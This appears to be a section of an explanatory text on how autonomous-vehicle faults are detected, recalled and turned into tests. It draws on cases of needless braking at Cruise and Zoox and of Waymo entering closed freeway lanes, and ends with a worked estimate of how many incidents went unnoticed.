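Cruise changed its perception, prediction and planning software during 2023 and while its operations were paused from October 2023 to May 2024. It did not file a recall until August 2024, after NHTSA asked for one. The recall covered 1,194 cars and recorded repairs that Cruise had already made.

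Cruise disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion, arguing that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do. This may be true, but a low rate doesn't show that any particular stop was justified.

The recall did not cover the immobilised cars. NHTSA found that their risk depended heavily on where they stopped and whether their hazard lights made them easy to notice, and none of the incidents it reviewed had led to a crash or injury. That is a reasonable way to assess danger, but a car that blocks a quiet street for an hour would be rated low risk.

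### Zoox and the motorcyclists

Two crashes four days apart led to the Zoox investigation. In both, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Toyota Highlander that Zoox was testing with a safety driver. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which opened the case in May, describes the injuries as minor.

In the first crash, in Las Vegas on April 24, 2024, the car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it while a motorcyclist behind was accelerating, apparently to overtake. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025), this fault occurred when the light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk.

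The second crash happened in San Francisco. A motorcyclist riding between lanes approached quickly and crossed behind the car from left to right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked.

NHTSA then asked Zoox for hard-braking events from its logs, which were again selected using thresholds. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) gives a final count of four collisions, three of them with injuries. The crash order required reports of only three of the four, so the other was found through the company's data.

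Zoox imposed temporary measures the day after each of the first two crashes. It updated its test cars in July 2024 and its driverless robotaxis in November, and filed a recall in March 2025. According to The Robot Report, Zoox also gave its safety drivers and remote operators extra training. Like Cruise, Zoox had argued that the braking was not a defect because the situations were unlikely and the harm was minor.

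Zoox told NHTSA that neither fault had recurred after April 28, 2024. This is encouraging, but the temporary measures were in force for part of that time, so the software was not solely responsible. Fixing these two causes of hard braking didn't remove the others, since Zoox's test drivers were still complaining of it in July 2026.

In all the Cruise and Zoox crash reports that started these cases, somebody was close behind the braking car. If the road behind had been empty, the same needless braking would not have caused a crash, and neither company would have had to report it.

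### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes in 2026 concerned safety failures, but it shows how a fault can survive several rounds of detection and repair:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Waymos drive past ramp-closure signs into Phoenix construction zones six times |
| May 18 | Seven Waymos drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
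| June 16–29 | Waymo updates the software on 3,871 cars, and starts to resume freeway service on June 25 |
| October 1 – November 6 | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| November 6 | Waymo updates the software to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| November 9 | Three more Waymos enter coned-off lanes |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
| November 17 | Waymo announces a pause in freeway service nationwide |
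| November 19 | Waymo files two recalls |

The June recall report gives two possible causes for the Bay Area incidents. The cars may not have recognised the construction zone, or they may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Avoiding hazards is normally right, but not if it means driving between cones into a lane where people are working. The June update changed the order of priorities and made cars slow down if they detected a possible construction zone.

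*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the update of November 6 and the three entries a few days later. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates an incident with three Waymos on Highway 101 to November 5, the day before the update. This may be a separate incident, or one of the dates may be wrong.

The ban also followed an incident on Highway 280 in San Francisco, where the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break, in which a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all lanes to stop anyone from passing and clear the road ahead. A Waymo tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. A driver's video of the attempt spread widely (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

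California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the repeated entries into construction zones posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Its restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. The nationwide pause affected all five areas where Waymo offered freeway rides: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

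The closed-lane recall covers 4,488 cars. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents, so an oracle that relied on crash reports would have missed all of them. Rivers reported on November 30 that Waymo was still working on a lasting fix and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

### When an officer overrides the rules

The second recall concerned intersections where an officer directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall came after a collision. The Waymo involved had been following an officer's directions when something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. Waymo finished updating the software on November 6, before filing the recall.

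A human driver who has just seen an officer's raised hand will keep waiting if a bus passes between them. An automatic check would also have to keep track of the last instruction and whether it still applies. A car that was correctly waiting for the officer would fail the LawBreaker rule that a car should move off at a green light.

Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that driving is partly social behaviour, and lists other cases that simple rules don't settle. For example, the person waving cars through a red light might not be an officer, or the police might send a robotaxi onto a freeway where it isn't allowed to drive. A written rule could include an exception for each case, but only after somebody has thought of it or seen a car handle it badly.

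### Turning an incident into a test

Waymo describes a cycle that starts with driving on real roads:

1. The Critic flags poor driving in the logs.
2. Waymo generates better ways to handle the same events and adds them to the training data.
3. The retrained system drives in simulation, and the Critic checks whether the problem is gone.
4. Waymo releases the new version if its safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

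An engineer can also turn an incident into a permanent test. For the Las Vegas crash, the test would include a light that has just turned green, a cyclist near the adjacent crosswalk and a motorcycle behind the car. The engineer could vary the cyclist's position and the motorcycle's speed, and run each variation several times. Needless braking caused the crash, so the test should fail the car for it even when the motorcycle is too far back to hit the car.

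The new test needs an oracle too. For the cyclist, the engineer has to decide how much braking is reasonable at each distance. Braking might be right if the cyclist is turning towards the car, so a test that forbids it could make the next version dangerous.

Even a good test may cover too narrow a set of situations. After the Phoenix incidents, Waymo improved how its cars dealt with freeway closures, but a month later seven cars drove between cones near San Francisco. Something similar happened with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymos that stopped for a bus, then set off while its lights were still flashing. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is now examining whether Waymo's software update failed, since most of the known violations happened after it.

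Cones, police cars and flashing lights drew attention to these failures. Subtler faults probably last longer, because a developer can't build a test from an incident that nobody noticed.

Comparing two channels gives a rough idea of how many incidents both have missed. Suppose that in one month, log triggers find 60 needless stops and complaints reveal 40, with 12 stops on both lists. Complaints therefore caught 12 of the 60 stops that the triggers found, or 20%. If they caught 20% of all needless stops, the total would be

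$$\frac{40}{0.2} = 200.$$

The two lists together contain 88 different stops, so 112 would have gone unnoticed.

This calculation assumes that a stop on one list is no more likely than any other stop to be on the other list. But a ten-minute stop on a busy street is likely to be on both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Some behaviour may have no chance of appearing on either list. If no trigger measures detours and the passenger is asleep, a car can drive five minutes out of its way without anyone finding out.
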